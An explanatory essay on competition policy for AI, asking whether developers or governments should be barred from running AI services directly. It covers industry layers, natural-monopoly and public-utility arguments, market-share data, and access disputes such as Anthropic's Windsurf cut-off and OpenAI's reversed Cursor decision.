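# Should governments or AI developers be barred from running AI services directly?

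## What it means to run an AI service directly

Some laws, known as line-of-business restrictions, bar an organisation from a market it could otherwise enter. Several American states forbid cities to sell broadband or make it hard for them to do so, and American law kept the telephone monopoly out of data processing for decades. The question here is whether legislatures should similarly bar AI developers or public bodies from running AI services directly. An AI developer, or lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company or institute that trains its own general-purpose models. A public body may be a government, an agency, a city, a public university or a publicly owned company.

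An AI service is access to a running AI model, sold or given to users, either on its own or inside a product such as a chatbot. An organisation runs a service directly when it operates that service for end users itself. It can also pay for someone else's service or supply a model to other sellers. A law can forbid one of these activities without forbidding the others.

### From a coding tool to a data centre and back

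Investors and scholars commonly divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on those beneath it, and a single request passes through all four.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool to fix a broken function. The tool is an application, a product that a company has built on a model for end users. It gathers context before sending anything to the model. A request from Cursor, a popular coding tool, typically contains recently viewed files, the conversation so far and relevant pieces of code. The request goes first to Cursor's servers in Amazon's cloud, then to whichever company hosts the model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Fireworks, a firm that runs models for other businesses.

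The tool's servers then send text to the host in an agreed format through an API (application programming interface), which lets other firms' software use a model. The host bills the tool's company, usually by the amount of text processed. The programmer need never deal with the host.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer fixed during training. In the data centre, specialised chips combine these weights with the text of the request to compute a reply fragment by fragment. Engineers call this step inference, to distinguish it from training. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and were first designed for images. The reply returns through the API to the tool's servers and then to the programmer's screen. Some companies inspect the traffic on the way. GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, runs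 requests and replies through its own filters for harmful content.

A few firms dominate the lower layers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of the GPUs used for AI at between 80 and 95 percent. Nvidia designs these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. All three also offer their own models and applications, so a company that sells AI applications may rent computers from a competitor.

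The model layer needs a finer division because outsiders can access a model in two ways. They can query it through an API, which doesn't give them its weights, or they can download the weights from a model hub, a website that stores models, then alter them and run the result on any computers they choose. The industry calls downloadable models open-weight and the rest closed.

Ramzanali compares the four layers to the industrial economy of around 1900, likening chips to coal, cloud computing to railways, models to steel mills and applications to factories. The comparison shows the order of dependence reasonably well, but it puts railways, the classic target of rules on fair carriage, at the cloud layer. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a duty of fair dealing one layer higher, on companies that sell access to models. Anyone drafting a bar has to specify which layer it covers,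 and even people who favour intervention can disagree about the choice.

### Funder, buyer, builder, supplier, operator

An organisation can take any of five roles in this chain, and many take several at once. A funder gives money or computing time so that others can build or run something. A buyer pays another organisation for a service or for access to a model. A model builder trains a model and may take no other role. A wholesale supplier runs a model and sells access to other sellers, normally through an API. A direct operator runs a service for end users, whether or not it trained the model.

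The company that builds a model often also supplies it wholesale, but other companies can supply it too. GitHub lists Amazon and Google as hosts of Anthropic's Claude models alongside Anthropic itself, and Microsoft's Azure cloud as a host of OpenAI's models. Amazon is therefore a wholesale supplier of models it did not train.

ChatGPT is the simplest case to classify because OpenAI both built the models and operates the chatbot. OpenAI also sells the models through an API, so it supplies companies whose products compete with its own. Advocates of a bar on developers have this combination of roles in mind.

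A start-up's tool looks similar on the screen but involves different roles. Zed, a code editor, sends requests to models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so its maker buys access to the models and runs the service directly, but did not build the models. According to Zed's *AI Privacy*, users can instead enter an API key bought from a model developer, which then handles the request under its own terms. The developer is then selling raw access directly to the end user and Zed provides only the editor, though the programmer might notice no difference except in billing.

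America.gov, the US government's chatbot, runs at least partly on Google's Gemini, as Google confirmed to Engadget in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. The government is both a buyer and a direct operator there, as Zed is when it passes on a request to Gemini. In South Korea's free national service, AI for All, the state provides GPUs and later some funding, while groups led by two telecom firms and the messaging company Kakao will run the service, according to Nam (2026) in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. A ban on direct operation by public bodies would cover the American arrangement but, on an ordinary reading, not the Korean one, because the Korean state is a funder.

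Open-weight models separate the builder from the operator most completely. GitHub offers its customers Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and runs it with Microsoft on computers in the United States. Customers' prompts never go to Moonshot. If American law barred Moonshot from running any service, American programmers could still use Kimi. The builder of a closed model keeps some control over services that other companies run. Anthropic, for example, keeps prompts and outputs from some of its models, including Claude Fable 5, for at least 30 days for safety review. It applies this condition on every platform that offers those models, so Zed cannot opt out for its users. Builders of open-weight models give up most of that control, but not always all of it. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta has required some heavy users of its downloadable Llama models to sign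 licences, whose terms could in theory favour some customers over others.

Classification gets harder when companies modify models or buy one another. Raptor mini, one of the models in Copilot, is an OpenAI model that Microsoft has fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular use. A statute that restricts "developers" would have to settle whether fine-tuning makes a company one. Microsoft also offers its own coding model in Copilot, alongside those it buys from other developers. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company, so a legal category that fitted Cursor in July would have been wrong by September. The product is now called Grok Build. Also in August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to the tool, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It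 reversed the decision on 2 December under a new agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). SpaceX now develops models, runs a service directly and buys from a competitor.

Much of what public bodies do in AI involves no end users. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, sort projects into six levels, from commercial components that anyone may use up to systems built entirely with public data, models and computers. Publicly funded supercomputers, such as the European Union's AI Factories, are at the third level, and Alia, a Spanish public model, is at the sixth. The scale measures openness, public purpose and public control, but not who serves the end user, so a government could train a model at the highest level and still leave every chatbot to private firms.

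### Degrees of restriction

A developer may train a model, sell access to it through an API and run a chatbot. Legislators who worry about that combination can choose among at least six measures, listed here from mildest to strictest.

| Restriction | What the law would require | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish prices, service policies and grounds for refusing customers | Run every part of the business, and openly favour its own chatbot |
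| Neutrality rule | Serve similar customers, its own products included, on similar terms | Run the chatbot and sell different tiers of access at different prices |
| Functional separation | Run model supply and the chatbot as separate units, with separate accounts or staff | Own both units and keep the profits of both |
| Wholesale-only rule | Supply other sellers and never end users | Train models and sell access to companies that make applications |
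| Structural separation | Give up ownership of either the model business or the chatbot business | Choose which of the two to keep |
| Outright ban | Run no AI service, wholesale or retail | Train models, license or publish the weights, and fund or buy services |

Each step up the scale addresses a weakness in the previous one. A start-up gains little from learning, in a published policy, that it will get slower service than the developer's own chatbot. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore combine disclosure with neutrality in their draft statute, which would forbid unreasonable discrimination in price, speed, usage limits and access to new versions of a model. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding start-up that lost its access to Anthropic's models in 2025.

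Neutrality is hard to check, however, when one of the customers is the developer itself. The price a company charges its own chatbot business only moves money within the company, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the chatbot's engineers saw a new model a month early. Functional separation makes such favours easier to detect, because separate accounts record the internal price and separate staff have to request information they once had without asking. But the common owner still gains when the chatbot beats its rivals. A wholesale-only rule addresses that motive by barring the developer from the retail business. Structural separation also bars a parent company from owning the model supplier and the chatbot through separate subsidiaries.

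The ranking is imperfect because structural separation would let OpenAI keep ChatGPT if it sold its model business, while a wholesale-only rule would not. The severity of a wholesale-only rule also depends on who counts as an end user. For example, a bank that connects an API to its internal systems does not resell the service. If the law treats the bank as an end user, developers would lose business customers like it, along with everyone who uses an editor like Zed with a personal API key. If the law treats the bank as a wholesale customer, the rule would mainly remove developers' own chatbots and coding tools from the market.

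The scale also applies to public bodies, though each measure does somewhat different things. If a city wanted to offer residents an AI assistant, disclosure would require it to publish the assistant's costs and subsidies. A neutrality rule would require the city to offer private sellers the computers or models its own assistant uses, on similar terms. Functional separation would put the assistant in a unit with its own accounts, which would show whether tax money was covering its losses. Under a wholesale-only rule, the city could host a model and leave private companies to sell assistants built on it. Structural separation would require the city to sell either the hosting or the assistant. An outright ban would still let the city give residents vouchers for a private service or buy one for its own staff.

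### Two bars with different purposes

A bar on developers is meant to stop a company that controls an input from harming rivals that need it by denying them the input or degrading it. Economists call this foreclosure. It requires that the company compete with its own customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that those customers have no good substitute. A coding tool that can switch to an equally good model within a day has much less to fear from a cut-off. The argument for this bar is therefore stronger the closer frontier AI comes to a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more.

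Supporters of a bar on public bodies argue that state competition is unfair, unwise, or both. It may be unfair because a government can cover losses from taxes, borrow cheaply and regulate the firms it competes with. Competitive neutrality, the principle that public ownership should give a seller neither an advantage nor a handicap, addresses that complaint. State competition may be unwise if officials spend public money on a service that private firms already provide better. These objections are separate from the case against developers, which concerns control of scarce inputs. A city that rents a model from Google and offers residents a free chatbot has no input to withhold from anyone, but it could still use tax revenue to undercut a local start-up. When a privately financed developer loses money on a chatbot, the loss falls instead on investors who chose the risk.

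One can therefore consistently support one bar and oppose the other. Narechania and Sitaraman come close to doing so. They include structural separation among the tools that regulators could apply to private AI companies, and they also recommend public options, which are publicly provided services that compete with private ones, because these would add competition and guarantee a baseline of open access. Someone who trusts competition among developers and distrusts the state as a seller could consistently hold the opposite views. The two arguments apply together only in a case such as a government that trains a leading model, supplies it to private firms and also runs its own chatbot, because that government would both control an input and be backed by taxpayers.

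Laws that keep organisations out of markets often contain one or both of two exceptions. The approval exception lets the organisation enter with the consent of a named authority, such as a regulator, a court or the local electorate. The spare-capacity exception lets it sell capacity that it built for a permitted purpose and does not currently need.

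## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly or a public utility

Arguments for restricting AI developers often rest on one of two claims. Some economists contend that frontier AI is, or is becoming, a natural monopoly, which is a claim about its costs. Other people compare AI to electricity or water and call it a public utility, a legal category that has included slaughterhouses and insurers as well as power companies. An industry can be a public utility in this sense without being a natural monopoly.

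### One firm's costs against two

Let C(q) be the cost of producing a quantity q. A market in which buyers want a total of Q is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. Several firms may in fact be competing in such a market, and the definition leaves open what price a lone firm would charge.

Some invented figures show how the condition applies to AI. Suppose that training a frontier model costs $10 billion, and that serving it costs $2 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Users want 10 billion units of a million tokens each. One firm would spend $10 billion on training and $20 billion on serving, an average of $3 per unit. Two firms that split the market equally would each spend $10 billion on training and $10 billion on serving, for a total of $40 billion, or $4 per unit. An unequal split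 would cost the same, because the smaller firm would still have to train a whole model.

Any industry with a fixed cost and a constant cost for each further unit meets the definition of a natural monopoly, however small the fixed cost is. In practice, what matters is how much a second firm would raise the average cost. If demand in the example grew tenfold, the average cost would be $2.10 with one firm and $2.20 with two, so the second firm would add less than 5 percent, compared with a third before.

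Cheaper production also doesn't guarantee cheaper service. If the two firms sold identical models, each would gain by slightly undercutting the other to take its customers at any price above $2. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At $2 neither firm recovers its training costs, so one may eventually leave. If the survivor then charged $5, users would have been better off paying $4 and supporting two firms.

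### What weakens the result

The example treats all tokens as interchangeable. If one model is better at law and another at programming, the second $10 billion buys users something new. Duplication costs users $1 per unit in the example, so the second model is worth having if the added variety is worth more than $1 per unit to them on average. Buyers seem to care about such differences. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many companies' models. They found that no single model dominated across uses.

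A fall in training costs would also shrink the penalty, but at the frontier these costs have been rising. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices, describes training costs as growing exponentially between 2020 and 2026 while the price of using models fell. It reports that a 10 percent higher training cost goes with only about a 4 percent higher price, and attributes this to developers spreading the cost over more users.

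Cheap imitation has a stronger effect. If the second firm can match the first for $1 billion, two firms together spend $31 billion, or $3.10 per unit, and the natural monopoly nearly disappears. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, since it matched or beat its American rivals with a fraction of their resources. But the leader has to recover $10 billion from customers and the follower only $1 billion, so a leader that expects quick imitation may not train the model.

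Limits on serving capacity can reverse the result. Suppose that a firm serves its first 5 billion units at $2 each, then runs out of its best sites and power contracts and pays $5 for each further unit. One firm would spend $45 billion to serve the whole market, while two equal firms would spend a total of $40 billion. Splitting the market lowers the total cost in this way only if the limit applies to each firm separately. When the whole industry is short of chips, dividing customers among more sellers doesn't produce more chips.

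Both kinds of shortage exist. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the chipmaker TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that binds chips and memory into AI processors, which limits everyone. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, which probably hurts newcomers more than companies that already have power. MacCarthy and Klaus, in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, argue that the shortage of computing capacity may be temporary and that builders could end up with too much capacity.

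The example also combines training and serving, which the industry already separates. All the economies of scale come from training. Serving costs $2 per unit whether one company does it or ten, so ten hosts could run a single company's model, as Amazon and Google run Anthropic's, without raising the total cost. A natural monopoly in training would therefore not imply one in the chatbots and coding tools built on the model. A wholesale-only rule makes most sense when one or two companies build the models and the retail market can support many sellers.

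### How economists have changed their assessment

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites Narechania's 2022 argument that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly even under narrow economic definitions. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) makes the case in detail, pointing to high training costs and very low costs of use, scarce talent, data and computing power, and the advantages of moving first. Vipra and Korinek were responding in part to a leaked memo in which a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier against new competitors. They applied their argument only to the most capable models and expected intense competition among the rest. They recommended regulating the leaders like public utilities.

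At that time OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, but fourteen months later Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 labs whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4. On a popular leaderboard where users choose the better of two replies, they could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra thought this looked close to Bertrand competition, in which rivals with similar products cut prices to near cost.

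They kept the natural-monopoly argument but made it conditional. Spending on computing power for frontier training had roughly tripled each year, and a market of a given size can support fewer firms as that spending rises. But the market was growing too, and they thought it unclear whether spending or the market would grow faster. The pressure towards a single firm increases only when costs grow faster than demand. In the invented example, if the training cost and demand both triple, the averages stay at $3 and $4.

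Economists also disagree about data. Developers can use what people type, and how they rate the replies, to improve an AI model, and the better model then attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop mathematically. The outcome depends on a ratio, roughly how strongly use improves the AI model compared with how quickly the resulting data lose their value. Above a critical ratio, the market tends towards a natural monopoly, even if no firm behaves anticompetitively. The paper argues that training on human feedback and on machine-generated data is pushing the industry over that threshold.

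Korinek and Vipra give reasons to doubt that the loop is so powerful. User data were not the main source of improvement in the models they studied, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if extra data bring sharply diminishing returns. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans distinguishes the market for training data from the market for the data a finished model uses to make predictions. A company might dominate only one of these markets.

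Customers' own experience can also lock them in. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that adapts one developer's model for its own users and learns to do so at lower cost over time. When a competitor arrives, the company has more reason to stay if those lessons apply only to the first developer's model than if it can reuse them with other models. A company whose coding tool already offers models from several developers has presumably learned lessons it can reuse.

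*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rejects the monopoly forecast. It predicts many providers, near-commodity prices, and most of the value going to users, and it compares the result to the electricity grid. This comparison is awkward for the paper because power lines are a standard example of a natural monopoly. Several companies can generate power for the same region, but it would be wasteful for each to build its own lines. The paper's forecast therefore depends on AI models being more like power stations than power lines.

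### Market shares and switching

OpenAI dominated the early market for generative AI. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce, its models accounted for 69 percent of spending at the end of 2023, with 39 percent through OpenAI's own products and 30 percent through Microsoft's. Google had 7 percent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* shows OpenAI's share falling rapidly, from 65 percent in early 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months.

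Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

| Measure | Date | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model market, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
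| The same | Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| The same | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Use on OpenRouter, Akimitsu | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |

The study describes the market of early 2026, which scored 2,086, as only moderately concentrated. That label fits the 2,500 threshold for high concentration that American agencies adopted in 2010, but Akimitsu notes that they lowered it to 1,800 in 2023, which makes the market highly concentrated by the newer standard. Akimitsu's own figure is well below 1,800, with the largest provider at 19 percent. The two results come from different data, so the drop between the last two rows of the table isn't a trend.

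Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January 2026 to 33 percent in June, while DeepSeek took a clear lead, the newspaper Dawn reported. By July, according to Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of use. Price was one reason for the shift. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Politics also contributed, at least towards the end. In early June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans off its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took them offline because it could not easily screen its users. According to Dawn, the episode led businesses to look for models that no company or government could withdraw.

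These figures overstate how much of the business changed hands. OpenRouter is one platform, built for customers who like to switch, and its market shares measure usage rather than revenue. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much as the others, a 66 percent share of tokens would bring in about 16 percent of the revenue. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical study of how a model supplier might shut out its rivals, counts three major sellers of API access to large businesses in April 2026, far fewer than the dozen or so providers on OpenRouter.

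Evidence on switching is mixed as well. Oren Michels, who runs the start-up Barndoor AI, told Dawn that large companies used to choose one lab and that now "no one buys only one". Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were using several models, but that most still concentrated their use on one. Both can be true, since a firm can hold accounts with three labs and send nearly all its work to one of them. The spare accounts may be enough to give the firm bargaining power with its main supplier, if it can move the work in days rather than months. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) lists Fradkin, a co-author of the study, as a principal economist at Amazon. Amazon sells access to several developers' models.

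The same study shows the risk of extrapolation. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, quotes the economists' finding that open models had stayed below 30 percent of tokens despite being much cheaper. They inferred that buyers valued something in closed models that intelligence scores didn't measure. Within about eight months, Chinese open models alone had more than twice that share on OpenRouter. Either the quality buyers valued had become less important or open models had acquired it. Dawn mentions that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came close to the best American models on several benchmarks.

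Buyers with the most demanding work may still have few choices. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that cheap open models will take customers who place a low value on AI, while those who value it highly stay with premium models. The seller of a premium model should then cut its prices mainly for the customers in between. If that is right, average prices can fall steeply while a few developers keep considerable power over the customers who value AI most. Average prices have fallen, and Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, put the decline in the price of a given level of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold.

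A customer who won't use Chinese models faces a more concentrated market too. An American defence contractor, for instance, may be unable to use the models that provide much of the competition on OpenRouter. Akimitsu calculates a second index from the nationality of the organisations that release frontier models. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, as the United States and China pulled ahead of other countries.

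### The serial-monopoly reply

A market can change leaders without being competitive. In a serial monopoly, one firm dominates until a better product displaces it, and then the new firm dominates. Buyers always face a powerful seller, even though the seller changes. Someone who believes AI works like this can accept Demirer and colleagues' finding that leading models and companies change often, and still want to regulate whichever company is ahead.

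Serial monopoly looks like the wrong description of the market for everyday work such as summarising documents. If it described the whole market, the leader's share would stay high even as the leader changed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* instead reports that the leader's share has fallen by about half, and no company had even a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026.

The natural monopoly description fits better at the top of the market, where a new model may be the only one able to do certain work for some weeks or months. Haitham Mengad, whose start-up develops AI for music, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him realise that "it's almost like a drug". A temporary lead gives a developer power over customers who have built products around its model. But it is a poor basis for a permanent bar, because the company that holds it when a legislature starts drafting may have lost it by the time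 the law takes effect. A rule for all frontier developers would avoid that problem, but it would also bind companies without that power.

Korinek and Vipra describe a more worrying sequence, in which competition is only the first stage. Many digital platform markets of the early 2000s went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses, which investors tolerated because each hoped to own the eventual winner. Then most of the companies failed or sold out, and the survivors began to charge monopoly prices. Low concentration and low prices in 2026 would not rule out a similar shake-out. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier already helped bring about the deals in which larger companies absorbed much of Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai.

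AI differs from those platforms in two ways that make the same outcome less likely. Network effects are weak, since ChatGPT is not much more useful to one person when a neighbour also has it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a surviving monopolist would have to compete with the last good open-weight models its rivals released. That would limit what it could charge for models of similar quality.

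That limit protects users only as long as someone keeps releasing open models near the frontier. Meta has stepped back from doing so, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models as strong as Mythos are considered risky, China won't want them to be open either. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that old platforms lacked. A lab with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, so its lead may widen with each round unless further progress becomes much harder. If the lead does keep widening, the series of monopolies would end with one that nobody could displace. Market shares from 2026 can't show whether this will happen, because they measure the use of released models and the loop depends on models that labs keep internal.

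### The test for a public utility

The legal category of public utility is older and less strictly defined than the economic concept of natural monopoly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he foresees intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water". *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) examines what that would mean in law. American public-utility law once covered blacksmiths, wharves and grain elevators as well as railways and telephones. Lawmakers decided which businesses to include by looking for what Sitaraman calls a family resemblance to those already covered, without a checklist.

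He lists the features that members of the family tend to share. They supply inputs for many other activities, and they sell services rather than goods, so customers can't store or trade what they buy. Something also limits competition among them, whether natural monopoly or oligopoly, network effects, or the firms' need to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders. Another possible limit is what he calls functional monopoly, in which a customer has only one realistic seller at the point of sale or would pay too much to switch. These features fit some of the four layers of the AI industry better than others.

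| Feature | Chips | Cloud computing | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to many activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, as with coding tools |
| Service, not a tradable good | No: buyers can store and resell chips | Yes | Yes through an API, much less so for downloaded weights | Yes |
| Natural monopoly or oligopoly | Very strong: one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI processors | Three firms have 63 percent | High fixed costs, but many sellers | Weak: a start-up can rent its model |
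| Network effects | Some, through shared software | Limited | Weak | Usually weak |
| Functional monopoly | Strong for buyers tied to one chip's software | Strong once a customer's data and systems are in place | Varies with the task | Mostly habit |
| Need to interconnect | Little | Some, for customers using several clouds | Little | Little |

Cloud computing is the layer most like a public utility. Chips are the most concentrated layer but among the least like a utility, because a chip is a good that its buyer can take away. *An Antimonopoly Approach* recommends industrial policy for chips, meaning public support for new production, with attention to the power of the dominant firms. Akimitsu also favours industrial policy for chips, arguing that American antitrust law can't reach much of the supply chain because it is in foreign or state hands.

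Whether a model is more like a service or a good depends on how the customer gets access to it. A company that pays for a closed model through an API receives a service and can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. A company that downloads open weights has something much closer to a good, because it can keep the model indefinitely and change its host. Closed models at the frontier therefore most resemble a utility, and the resemblance fades as open models catch up.

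The utility analogy fits applications worst, yet applications are what the proposed bar would remove developers from. If anything justifies treating developers as utilities, it is that they supply models. Anyone who relies on the analogy still has to explain why a company with power over the supply of models should stay out of applications.

Public-utility status doesn't supply that explanation. Sitaraman stresses that lawmakers never regulated all such industries in the same way, and the centre he directs, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has published different proposals for different layers of AI. Its *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists structural separation, neutrality and interoperability among its proposals for the cloud. For models, it lists the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted. It also proposes restructuring AI markets after a financial crash with a "Glass-Steagall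 for AI", named after the 1933 American law that separated commercial from investment banking.

The most familiar utilities serve the public directly. Water companies pipe water into homes, and in many places the company that owns the power lines also sells the electricity. Legislators usually responded to these companies' market power by regulating their prices and requiring them to serve everyone, while still letting them sell to the public. So calling an AI developer a utility is a better argument for requiring it to deal fairly than for banning it from running a chatbot. The analogy is an even weaker argument for keeping governments out of AI services, since cities have owned waterworks and electricity companies for more than a century.

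## The case for keeping AI developers out of applications

A better argument for a bar on developers than the public-utility analogy starts from a conflict of interest, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI compete with their own customers. It has four premises:

1. Application makers depend on a few developers for their models.
2. A developer that also sells applications can gain by harming the application makers it supplies.
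3. Milder rules, such as a neutrality rule, would not catch this harm.
4. Users would gain more from separating the two businesses than they would lose by giving up integrated products.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. Prominent critics of the developers accept the claims about dependence and incentives but do not support a bar. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, write that building applications is not itself the problem, and ask for a ban on unjust discrimination instead. Sitaraman (2023), in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, told a US Senate forum that separation stops a business from favouring itself or using its power in one market to win another. But he recommended separating cloud computing from the layers above it, and suggested non-discrimination rules for models.

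### Disputes over access to models

In April 2025 OpenAI began talks to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up with revenue of about $100 million a year, for $3 billion. Windsurf's tool ran by default on a Claude model the start-up had fine-tuned, so Anthropic supplied Windsurf while competing with it through its own coding tool, Claude Code. In early May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would withdraw access to Claude 3 models.

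Windsurf objected in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, still publishes. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude. Other companies that host Claude could replace only some of the lost capacity, so Windsurf ended free users' direct access to the models and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf were the main reason for the cut-off, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

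OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company in July. By 16 July paying users had direct access to Claude again, including the newer Sonnet 4. Windsurf competed with Claude Code both before the cut-off and after Anthropic restored access, so protecting Claude Code can't have been Anthropic's main motive. Anthropic cut access when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf and restored it after the purchase failed. If Anthropic had been limited to wholesale supply, it would have had much the same reason to refuse a tool owned by OpenAI. But if the law had barred every developer from applications, OpenAI could not have tried to buy Windsurf.

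Another dispute was over how Anthropic's customers paid. Tools such as OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code, let people use their flat-rate Claude subscriptions by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as the company's own software. Anthropic blocked them on 9 January 2026. Garry's List (2026), a critical account, complains that the company gave no warning, that tools broke overnight and that Google followed within days. Anthropic mainly cited technical instability, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. In May the company let outside tools back onto paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit for their use. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) links the change to AI agents, which can use up computing resources far faster than people do. That explains the strain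 on flat-rate plans, but it may not explain why outside tools are treated differently, since Claude Code is an agent too.

In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, now called Grok Build, for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead, and it completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Musk had acknowledged that xAI used OpenAI's models to generate training data and called this standard practice in the industry.

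Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. IDC (2026) nonetheless thought the decision strengthened OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, by removing a leading alternative.

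The cut-off never happened, as OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and then reached the agreement of 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats two guesses by the news site TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity.

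Anthropic aimed at least two other restrictions directly at competing developers. In August 2025 it withdrew OpenAI's own API access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch, according to AI Central. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan write, it curtailed xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer that xAI was itself a customer of.

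The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined a similar conflict between cloud companies and AI developers in a 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covers Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's $8 billion and Google's $2.55 billion investments in Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals might lead a cloud company to limit other developers' access to computing, and could make it harder for a developer to change clouds. The cloud companies also received confidential technical and business information that they could use to build competing products. Ramzanali and Rajan highlight the finding that one cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for its leading chips in order to serve a large developer it had partnered with.

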